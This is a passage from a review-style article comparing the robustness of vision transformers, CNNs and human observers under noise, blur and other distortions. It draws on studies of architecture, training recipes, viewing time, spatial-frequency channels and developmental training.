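*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) gives a mathematical argument that self-attention is always a low-pass filter. Intuitively, a weighted average always lies between its lowest and highest inputs, so repeated averaging makes the patches more alike. According to the paper, the other parts of a ViT can only slow the loss of high frequencies, because they amplify high and low frequencies by the same factor. It treats the smoothing as a defect because the patches in very deep networks become too similar to be useful.

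Park and Kim's measurements do not fit this account completely. They found that the small networks between the attention steps strengthen high frequencies relative to low ones, as does self-attention in the early layers. They accept the proof for the table of attention weights but point out that it does not guarantee how a whole attention block behaves, since the block also multiplies the vectors by learned matrices. Smoothing is best regarded as a strong tendency of trained ViTs rather than an unavoidable result of their design.

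### Where averaging stops helping

Noise also affects the attention weights, because the network calculates them from the noisy patches. Suppose the network compares a patch showing a dog's ear with ten others. The patch with the snout scores 2 and the nine background patches score 0. The softmax gives the snout a weight of e²/(e² + 9), or 0.45. If noise lowers the snout's score to 1 and raises one background patch's score to 2, the snout's weight drops to 0.15 and that background patch gets 0.41. The average still contains less noise than a single patch, but background patches now make up 85% of its weight, up from 55%.

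A ViT's accuracy under increasing noise is at least consistent with this kind of breakdown. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) reports results for DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, on images with five levels of corruption.

| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 74.3% | 69.1% | 57.2% | 38.3% | 16.1% |
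| Defocus blur | 63.5% | 56.7% | 44.0% | 34.0% | 25.9% |

Accuracy under noise fell by 17 percentage points over the first three levels and by 41 over the last two. Whatever protects this network from mild noise fails when the noise is severe. Any accuracy curve will be steep somewhere, and these figures cannot show whether the attention weights caused the steeper fall here.

Blur removes information instead of adding random errors, so averaging patches cannot undo it. The architecture could help only indirectly, if a network that makes little use of fine detail loses less accuracy when that detail disappears. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) provides some evidence for this. It removed high frequencies from ImageNet photographs and found that CNNs depended on them more than ViTs did. Smoothing may therefore explain an advantage over CNNs on blurred images, but it does not explain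 why people outperformed the best models on them in 2021.

### Comparisons with matched training

If patches and self-attention make a network robust, a vision transformer should be more robust than a CNN of similar size trained on the same images in the same way. Early comparisons often did not control for size and training. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) point out that researchers had compared ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, with ViT-B, which has about 86 million and was trained differently.

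They chose DeiT-S instead, which has about 22 million weights, and trained it and ResNet-50 only on ImageNet-1K, with 100 passes through the training images for each. The two networks reached almost the same accuracy on clean photographs. A lower ImageNet-C score is better. Accuracy on stylised images is low for every network because the test has 1,000 categories instead of 16.

| Network and training | Clean photographs | ImageNet-C score | Stylised images |
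|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual CNN recipe | 76.9% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S's recipe | 76.3% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 48.0 | 13.0% |
| ResNet-101, 300 passes | 80.2% | 45.8 | 11.9% |
| DeiT-S, 300 passes | 79.9% | 42.8 | 15.1% |

DeiT-S was more robust in every comparison. Training ResNet-50 to imitate DeiT-S's outputs did not close the gap. After this training, ResNet-50 scored 54.2 on ImageNet-C, while a DeiT-S that had learned from a ResNet-50 scored 49.3. Bai and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from the transformer's self-attention-like architecture and has little to do with the training recipe.

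By their own figures, the training recipe plays a larger role. A better recipe for ResNet-50 reduced the gap on ImageNet-C from 9.9 points to 4.3. The gap was 3.0 points with longer training and a ResNet of similar accuracy, although this ResNet had twice as many weights as DeiT-S. Something in the architecture probably accounts for the rest, but the experiment compares whole networks, which differ in many ways besides self-attention.

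Bai and colleagues traced a difference in another kind of robustness to a small design detail, the activation function. They trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S on adversarial images, which contain tiny changes calculated to cause errors. ResNet-50 was then correct on 32.3% of new adversarial images and DeiT-S on 40.3%. Replacing ResNet-50's activation function with the smoother one used in DeiT-S raised its score to 40.3% as well.

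#### CNNs with parts borrowed from transformers

Two members of the same team, with two other researchers, soon argued against the 2021 conclusion in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022). They added features of a ViT to CNNs one at a time, but never self-attention. They started from four variants of ResNet, trained them all with DeiT's 300-pass recipe and kept the computation per image close to that of DeiT-S.

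One of the changes is directly relevant to the patch calculation. A standard ResNet first shrinks the image in stages, with a 7 × 7 filter and then a step that keeps the largest of nine neighbouring values. Wang and colleagues replaced these layers with a ViT's patch projection, using patches of different sizes. In a separate test they used four successive layers of 3 × 3 filters, which shrink the image as much as 16 × 16 patches do but more gradually. The table shows one of the four variants.

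| Network | Clean photographs | ImageNet-C score | Stylised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified ResNet, standard first layers | 79.7% | 50.1 | 10.6% |
| with 4 × 4 patches | 79.6% | 51.2 | 11.4% |
| with 8 × 8 patches | 79.9% | 47.6 | 12.7% |
| with 16 × 16 patches | 78.5% | 44.3 | 17.0% |
| with four layers of 3 × 3 filters | 79.6% | 48.4 | 16.2% |
| with all three borrowed features | 79.4% | 42.3 | 18.6% |
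| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 42.8 | 16.2% |

Patches of 16 × 16 pixels improved the ImageNet-C score of all four variants by four to six points but lowered clean accuracy. The gradual reduction improved the score by less than two points at best. One would expect this difference if combining 256 pixels in a single step protects against noise. The evidence is indirect, though, because noise is only part of the ImageNet-C score. The researchers also added layers later in the network to keep the computation constant, and those layers may have contributed to the improvement.

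On stylised images the two methods performed almost equally well in all four variants, so the gain there does not depend on combining the pixels in a single step. It may come from processing the image on a coarser grid or from the additional later layers. The paper's claim that the small-filter version contributes little to robustness holds for ImageNet-C but not for stylised images.

The second borrowed feature was a larger filter in the later layers. Increasing its width from 3 to as much as 13 positions generally improved robustness, though the gains were smaller at the largest sizes. The third was having fewer activation and normalisation layers, as in a transformer. Removing most of these layers improved the ImageNet-C score from 47.9 to 45.0 in one variant (lower is better).

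With all three features, every CNN variant scored better than DeiT-S on both corrupted and stylised images. Wang and colleagues trained each variant three times, and the average ImageNet-C scores were between 41.2 and 41.9, against 42.8 for DeiT-S (lower is better). This small margin may somewhat overstate the CNNs' advantage, because the researchers chose the best arrangement of layers by comparing many versions on the same tests, and did no such search for DeiT-S. But even matching DeiT-S without self-attention would be enough to show that self-attention is unnecessary for this degree of robustness.

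Patch size doesn't fully explain robustness either. Wang and colleagues report results for Swin-T, which has self-attention within small windows, and ConvNeXt-T, a 2022 CNN that copies many design choices from transformers. Both start with 4 × 4 patches. Swin-T's error on ImageNet-C was 48.4, higher than DeiT-S's, while ConvNeXt-T's was 41.6, slightly lower than DeiT-S's. ConvNeXt-T therefore reached a low error without large patches, perhaps helped by its higher accuracy on clean photographs (82.1%).

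#### Each network at its best

Matching the training recipe can also be unfair, because a recipe that suits one architecture may worsen another's performance. Bai and colleagues, for instance, shortened DeiT's normal training for their main comparison. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, object that such experiments reduce the performance of one architecture or the other. They instead gave each network its own established recipe and matched the data, with pretraining on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K.

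| Network | Clean photographs | Artistic renditions | Sketches | Cue-conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.5% | 62.5% | 48.6% | 30.6% |
| Swin-B | 84.7% | 59.6% | 45.1% | 27.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.0% | 43.2% | 18.2% | 30.8% |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 86.6% | 66.0% | 52.7% | 37.0% |
| Swin-L | 85.8% | 64.2% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 84.4% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 47.2% |

ConvNeXt was the most accurate on renditions and sketches at both sizes. ViT-L/16 did much better than the others on cue-conflict images, but Swin, which also uses self-attention, did worse on them than ConvNeXt. Pinto and colleagues found no clear winner. The comparison did not include noise or blur. ViT-B/16 was also so much weaker on clean photographs that its low scores elsewhere may have little to do with robustness.

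Another of their experiments tested whether self-attention makes a network use more of the image. They joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph and trained networks to sort the pairs into two groups. Either half was enough to identify the group. They then replaced either the digit or the photograph with a random one. Accuracy stayed close to 100% for nearly every network when the photograph was random, but fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, when the digit was random. The transformers had relied on the simple digit and ignored the photograph, just as the CNNs had. ViT-L/16 was a slight exception, at 96% and 53%. A network that can combine information from the whole image will therefore not necessarily learn to do so.

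None of these three studies used human answers, so they can show whether an architecture makes a network more accurate on degraded images, but not whether it makes the network fail on the same images as people. The closest matched comparison with human data, by Tuli and colleagues, had a single CNN and used only cue-conflict images. Wang and colleagues' networks would allow a better test because they differ in one feature at a time. Running them on the benchmark's noisy images would show whether larger patches raise the noise threshold and also error consistency with people.

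### Hybrids and newer comparisons

Hybrid networks, which combine convolution with self-attention, offer another way to test the effect of attention. Bai and colleagues attached a small DeiT to the output of a ResNet-18's later layers. The hybrid had about 21 million weights and was 2.5 percentage points more accurate than ResNet-50 on stylised images, but less robust than DeiT-S. Because the hybrid added entire transformer blocks, these results do not separate the effect of self-attention from that of the rest of the block.

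Park and Kim built a hybrid called AlterNet, based on their finding that convolution and self-attention have opposite effects on high frequencies. It replaces some of a ResNet's convolutions with self-attention, starting from the end of each stage of the network. They report that it outperformed CNNs on clean and corrupted CIFAR-100 images. *Machine Learning State-of-the-Art with Uncertainties* (2022) redrew their accuracy plot with estimates of statistical uncertainty and argued that the improvement on clean images may not be distinguishable from chance.

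In most of the more recent comparisons, ConvNeXt performs more like transformers than like older CNNs, but these studies test narrower questions. *uTHCD-C* (2026) tested nine architectures on corrupted images of handwritten Tamil characters. ConvNeXt had the lowest error relative to a VGG-16 network, at 0.75, followed by Swin at 0.83. Three CNNs designed to be small and fast did worse than VGG-16, with relative errors of 1.10 to 1.85, so CNNs differed from one another much more than ConvNeXt differed from Swin. The study included no plain ViT, and handwriting has little of the texture or background found in photographs.

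*Family Matters* (2025) tested seven architectures on ImageNet-C using a method that kept adapting the networks to the corrupted test images while hiding part of each image. When the method hid patches, ViTs and ConvNeXts both made far fewer errors than older CNNs. When it hid low frequencies, the accuracy of two ConvNeXts fell almost to chance once the sequence of corruptions reached defocus blur, while ViT-L/16 remained stable. The difference in robustness between ConvNeXts and ViTs can therefore depend heavily on the adaptation procedure. Because the networks were changing throughout the test, the ConvNeXts' drop may reflect failed adaptation more than an inability to recognise blurred objects.

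## Differences in how people see and learn as an explanation

Training data and architecture help explain why one network is more robust than another, but how networks compare with people also depends on how people see and what they have learned. The brain can process an image more than once, and adults have years of visual experience, starting with the blurred vision of a newborn. These differences could explain why people outperformed the best models on blurred images in 2021, and why people and models fail on different images.

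### Viewing time and feedback

Signals from the eye pass through a series of visual areas in the brain. Later areas also send signals back to earlier ones, and this feedback may help people make sense of an unclear picture. A standard vision transformer has no such feedback, so the benchmark limits it in people by showing each picture briefly and then showing a mask.

*Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* (Subramanian, Price and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy people gain from more time. Its 148 participants sorted ImageNet photographs into the benchmark's 16 categories. Each image stayed on the screen until the person answered, and a beep signalled when to answer. The delay before the beep was 500, 900, 1,100, 1,300 or 1,500 milliseconds, and it stayed the same throughout a block of trials. Fixing the delay matters because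 people who choose when to answer tend to take longer over hard images, which hides the benefit of the extra time.

Accuracy was close to chance at 500 milliseconds and rose gradually with more time, about equally steeply at every level of noise and blur. People did even better in practice trials without a beep, so they had probably not reached their best performance after 1.5 seconds. Part of the improvement may reflect more time to move the mouse, because the researchers replaced missing answers with random ones.

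The study compared people with CNN-based networks that can answer after different amounts of computation, but not with vision transformers. On degraded images, the best of these networks reached as little as 20% of the accuracy people had without a time limit. People's best timed result never fell below 40% of that accuracy.

Kul and Wills compared people with models that included vision transformers, but used undistorted photographs. People recognised 71% of the objects in full images after a 50-millisecond display and 94% when they could look for as long as they liked. CoCa, the most accurate model, scored 70%, and the vision transformers were close behind. Longer viewing alone therefore increased people's lead over the best model from 1 to 24 percentage points. But more time does not always put people ahead. People saw LAION-C's distorted images for 2.5 seconds, and the best model was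 still clearly more accurate than the best person on half of the distortions.

#### Whether feedback explains the different errors

Feedback in the brain might also explain why people and networks fail on different images. If the first forward pass resembles a network's and feedback then changes the answer, people's errors should be most like a network's when the display is very short. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026) tested this prediction in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, using six display times from 8.3 to 267 milliseconds. A mask followed each image, and people had 800 milliseconds to choose one of eight categories on a touchscreen. Some images had uniform noise of width 0.5 and some had a blur of σ = 5. Two of the ten networks were vision transformers, one pretrained on ImageNet-21K and one with CLIP.

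People correctly recognised about 40% of images after 17 milliseconds. At the longest display time, they recognised 91% of noisy images and 87% of blurred ones, compared with averages of 87% and 83% for the more modern networks. This small human lead depends on the choice of images, because the researchers had set the noise and blur levels to bring those networks' accuracy below 90%.

Error consistency (κ) between people and networks rose with display time and never exceeded the values from earlier work. Even when the display lasted only 17 milliseconds, people agreed more with one another than with the networks. Klein and colleagues conclude that feedback is unlikely to explain the difference in errors, which probably arises early in visual processing.

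The test is less decisive than it seems, because a difference in accuracy limits how high κ can be. If people score 40% and a network 87%, κ cannot exceed about 0.19. At the longest display time, people and the modern networks had similar accuracy on noisy images, and the limit was about 0.8. The test could therefore have missed a similarity between people and networks at short display times. Comparing each network with people at the display time where their accuracy is equal would largely remove this problem.

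The short displays did not rule out feedback either. People typically answered 694 milliseconds after the image appeared. Pressing a highlighted button took them 367 milliseconds, and signals need about 100 milliseconds to reach the brain areas that respond to particular objects. That leaves roughly 200 milliseconds in which feedback could have influenced the answer.

One result suggests that feedback helps people recognise blurred objects. When images were shown briefly, people found blurred ones harder to recognise than noisy ones, but the difference shrank with longer viewing. Klein and colleagues speculate that the brain can remove noise on the first forward pass but needs feedback to make up for missing detail. This could help explain people's advantage on blur, although the experiment did not measure feedback directly.

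### The range of spatial frequencies

People may also tolerate noise well because they rely on a narrow range of spatial frequencies, and noise outside that range affects them little. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) used critical-band masking to measure this range in 14 people and 76 networks.

The observers sorted greyscale photographs, reduced to 20% contrast, into the benchmark's 16 categories. The researchers added noise at four strengths in each of seven one-octave frequency bands, from coarse to fine. For each band, they found the noise strength that reduced accuracy to 50%. This strength is lowest for the frequencies an observer relies on most. They then fitted a bell curve to the seven results and took its width at half its height as the width of the observer's "channel".

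The human channel was 1.00 octave wide. The networks' channels were all more than twice as wide, ranging from 2.30 octaves for a ViT-B, the closest to people, to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

A channel's width could matter for pixel noise because a wider channel lets more of the noise through. Suppose two channels are centred on 40 cycles per image, meaning 40 repetitions of light and dark across the image. A one-octave channel then runs from about 28 to 57 cycles, and a 2.3-octave channel from about 18 to 89. In an image 224 pixels wide, noise that is independent between pixels has equal strength at all frequencies. A filter that passed only the narrower range would let through about 15% of the noise variance, and one that passed only the wider range about 47%. Real channels have no sharp edges and are not all centred on the same frequency, so these figures are only an illustration.

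A wide channel also has the advantage of letting a network use parts of the picture that people ignore. It evidently does not prevent high accuracy, since many recent models outperformed people under narrow-band noise in the comparison by Darvishi Bayazi and colleagues.

The link between channel width and robustness is mostly a correlation. In the 2023 study by Subramanian and colleagues, networks with narrower channels tended to have a higher shape bias, and channel width accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias. Among adversarially trained networks, however, those with wider channels better resisted adversarial attacks. The researchers suggest that narrowing a network's channel might make it more robust, but they did not test this by changing the channel.

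The exact width of the human channel is also uncertain, because the noise bands were an octave wide and an octave apart, so the method could hardly have detected a much narrower channel. These observers had unlimited time, so the brief display in the benchmark cannot explain the result.

### Early vision and childhood

Newborns see a blurred world with little contrast or colour, and their vision sharpens over time. This might encourage the brain to learn large shapes before fine texture. Networks normally train on sharp, colourful photographs from the start.

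*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) describes networks trained on images that change as human vision does between birth and the age of 25. In the main version, each pass through the training images represents two months of life. The method blurs the images to match how sharply people see at each age. For an image 224 pixels wide, the formula gives a blur of σ ≈ 9 for 20/600 vision and 0.3 for normal 20/20 vision. The method also blends each image with a greyscale copy, whose share falls as the simulated age rises.

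To imitate weak contrast sensitivity, they split the image into waves of different spatial frequencies and remove every wave whose power is below

T = P × β(1 − C)/max(t/λ, 1)

where P is the power of the strongest wave in the image, t is the age in months, and C is people's contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants β and λ set the initial threshold and how quickly it falls. For example, if β is 0.0001, C is 0.5 and t is below λ, the rule removes waves with less than 1/20,000 of the strongest wave's power. Weak waves mostly carry texture, while strong, low-frequency ones carry the overall layout.

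Developmental training raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 34% to between 70% and 90%, depending on the settings. It also raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including vision transformers. Lu and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on 16 kinds of degradation. Under severe noise, blur and weather effects, the network with developmental training was about twice as accurate as the ordinary one. The developmentally trained network's accuracy also fell with increasing blur roughly as people's did.

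The blur result partly reflects familiarity, because the network had trained on blurred images. Noise is a better test because no noise was added during training. Reducing contrast sensitivity alone improved robustness to most distortions, including noise, whereas blurring alone helped mainly with blur and compression. Parde and colleagues, by contrast, found that training CNNs on blurred images also made them more tolerant of noise. The difference may arise because the blur in the developmental diet fades as training continues.

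Lu and colleagues also shuffled the simulated ages to test whether their order mattered, and shape bias was clearly lower than with the natural order. This supports the developmental idea, but it does not show that the order improves recognition of noisy images, because shape bias predicts robustness poorly.

#### Infant-like training for vision transformers

Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, tested the order of training on corrupted images with both vision transformers and ResNets. The networks learned from about 35,000 video frames from a camera on a young child's head. Over the first 30% of training, the frames went from blurred to sharp and from nearly grey to full colour, and ordinary training followed. Throughout, the networks also learned to produce similar vectors for neighbouring frames, which often show the same object from slightly different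 angles.

The researchers used networks trained with DINO and SimCLR, two methods that don't need category labels, and then trained a simple classifier on each network's output. The table gives error scores for corrupted ImageNet photographs in 15 categories, so lower is better.

| Network and method | Ordinary training | Infant-like stages in order | Infant-like stages shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
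| ViT, SimCLR | 77.0 | 71.5 | 80.2 |
| ViT, DINO | 70.2 | 70.3 | 77.5 |
| ResNet, SimCLR | 71.3 | 64.8 | 73.2 |
| ResNet, DINO | 77.4 | 66.7 | 89.6 |

The natural order was better than the shuffled one for all four networks. Compared with ordinary training, the natural order helped both ResNets but only one of the vision transformers. But both transformers improved on corrupted frames from the child's video, where their error scores fell from 86.9 to 79.0 with SimCLR and from 79.6 to 76.0 with DINO.

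These gains may not come from blur and colour, because ordinary training did not include matching neighbouring frames. Cai and colleagues also do not make clear whether the shuffled version kept this matching to the end. If it did not, the ordered and shuffled versions differed in more than the order of their stages.

#### Children's robustness

If people became robust mainly by accumulating experience, young children should lose much more accuracy than adults when images are distorted. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. Separate groups saw salt-and-pepper noise, eidolon distortions and cue-conflict images. Each image appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a mask. The children then had unlimited time to point to one of 16 categories.

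Children aged four to six were less accurate than adults even on undistorted images, but as distortion increased, they lost about the same proportion of their initial accuracy as adults did. The children's lower scores came mainly from certain categories. They recognised 36% of undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but were nearly as good as adults at recognising airplanes. They apparently knew fewer categories, rather than being generally worse at coping with distortion.

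Huber and colleagues also compared the amount of visual experience. They estimated that 13- to 15-year-olds have made about 779 million eye fixations, the pauses in which the eyes take in most visual information. SWAG, a CNN trained on 3.6 billion images, was about as accurate as these teenagers on the more strongly distorted images. It had processed 7.2 billion images during training, counting repeats, which is over nine times the teenagers' number of fixations. Consecutive views are often nearly identical, and if only one new view per minute counted, the teenagers would have seen only four or five million images.

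These results make it unlikely that people need billions of images to become robust, but they do not show that children need little experience. By the same method of counting, a five-year-old has made roughly 200 million fixations. Children also see objects move and choose where to look, so they may learn more from a fixation than a network learns from a random web image. The comparison also somewhat favours people, because the noise and eidolon experiments used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier studies. All the networks were CNNs, so the study does not test how much data a vision transformer needs.

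Other visual abilities mature later. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* studied how children interpret two-tone images, which are photographs reduced to pure black and white. Four- and five-year-olds often found an object's parts when the outlines were clear, but when the outlines were broken, they tended to choose something with a similar local shape, such as a hat-like patch in the wrong place. Young children can therefore tolerate noise without interpreting every kind of degraded picture as adults do.

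### Practice with noisy images

Adults can still become better at recognising objects in noise. In *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks* (Jang and Tong, 2025), 20 people completed 800 training trials over four sessions of about an hour each. In every trial, a new picture emerged slowly from Gaussian noise. People stopped it when they recognised the object, chose one of 16 categories and received feedback.

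With training, people recognised objects through more noise while their accuracy stayed at about 90%. They also improved on a separate test with new pictures, so they had learned more than the training images. Jang and Tong trained six CNNs on noisy versions of the same 800 images. The trained networks tolerated more noise than people had before practice, but there was no significant difference once people had practised too. A network's lead over people on noisy images may therefore depend on training only the network.

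In a second experiment, 32 people practised with either animals or inanimate objects, such as vehicles and furniture, for 400 trials. Each group improved only on the category it had practised, though the difference between practised and unpractised categories was less certain for the group that practised with objects (p = 0.099). People apparently learned how particular categories look in noise, rather than a general way of ignoring it.

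Unlike people, CNNs that had previously seen only clean images became better at recognising noisy objects after training on noisy animals, and vice versa. The researchers then added a stage of training with moderate noise beforehand, until the networks were about as accurate as people had been before practice. Further training then improved only the practised categories, as it had in people.

Jang and Tong also found that training only the first four layers of VGG-19 mostly produced general improvement, while training only the last seven mostly improved performance on the practised categories. They infer that people had already gained the general improvement from everyday experience of rain, snow and other poor viewing conditions, and that practice refined later stages of visual processing.

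This account is plausible, but an inborn mechanism for removing noise could also give people high initial accuracy and leave them little general skill to learn. Thompson (2021), in *Noise increases the correspondence between artificial and human vision*, raised a similar concern about the earlier work by Jang, McCormack and Tong. She argued that people probably have built-in tendencies that current networks lack, and that experiments with two kinds of noise cannot settle how people generalise to other distortions.

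The benchmark's observers had a lifetime of experience with poor viewing conditions, so they were not completely untrained on distortions, though they may never have seen uniform noise. They were not experts either, because their practice pictures were undistorted. Jang and Tong's results suggest that a few hours of practice with the test's categories could raise their scores on noisy images.
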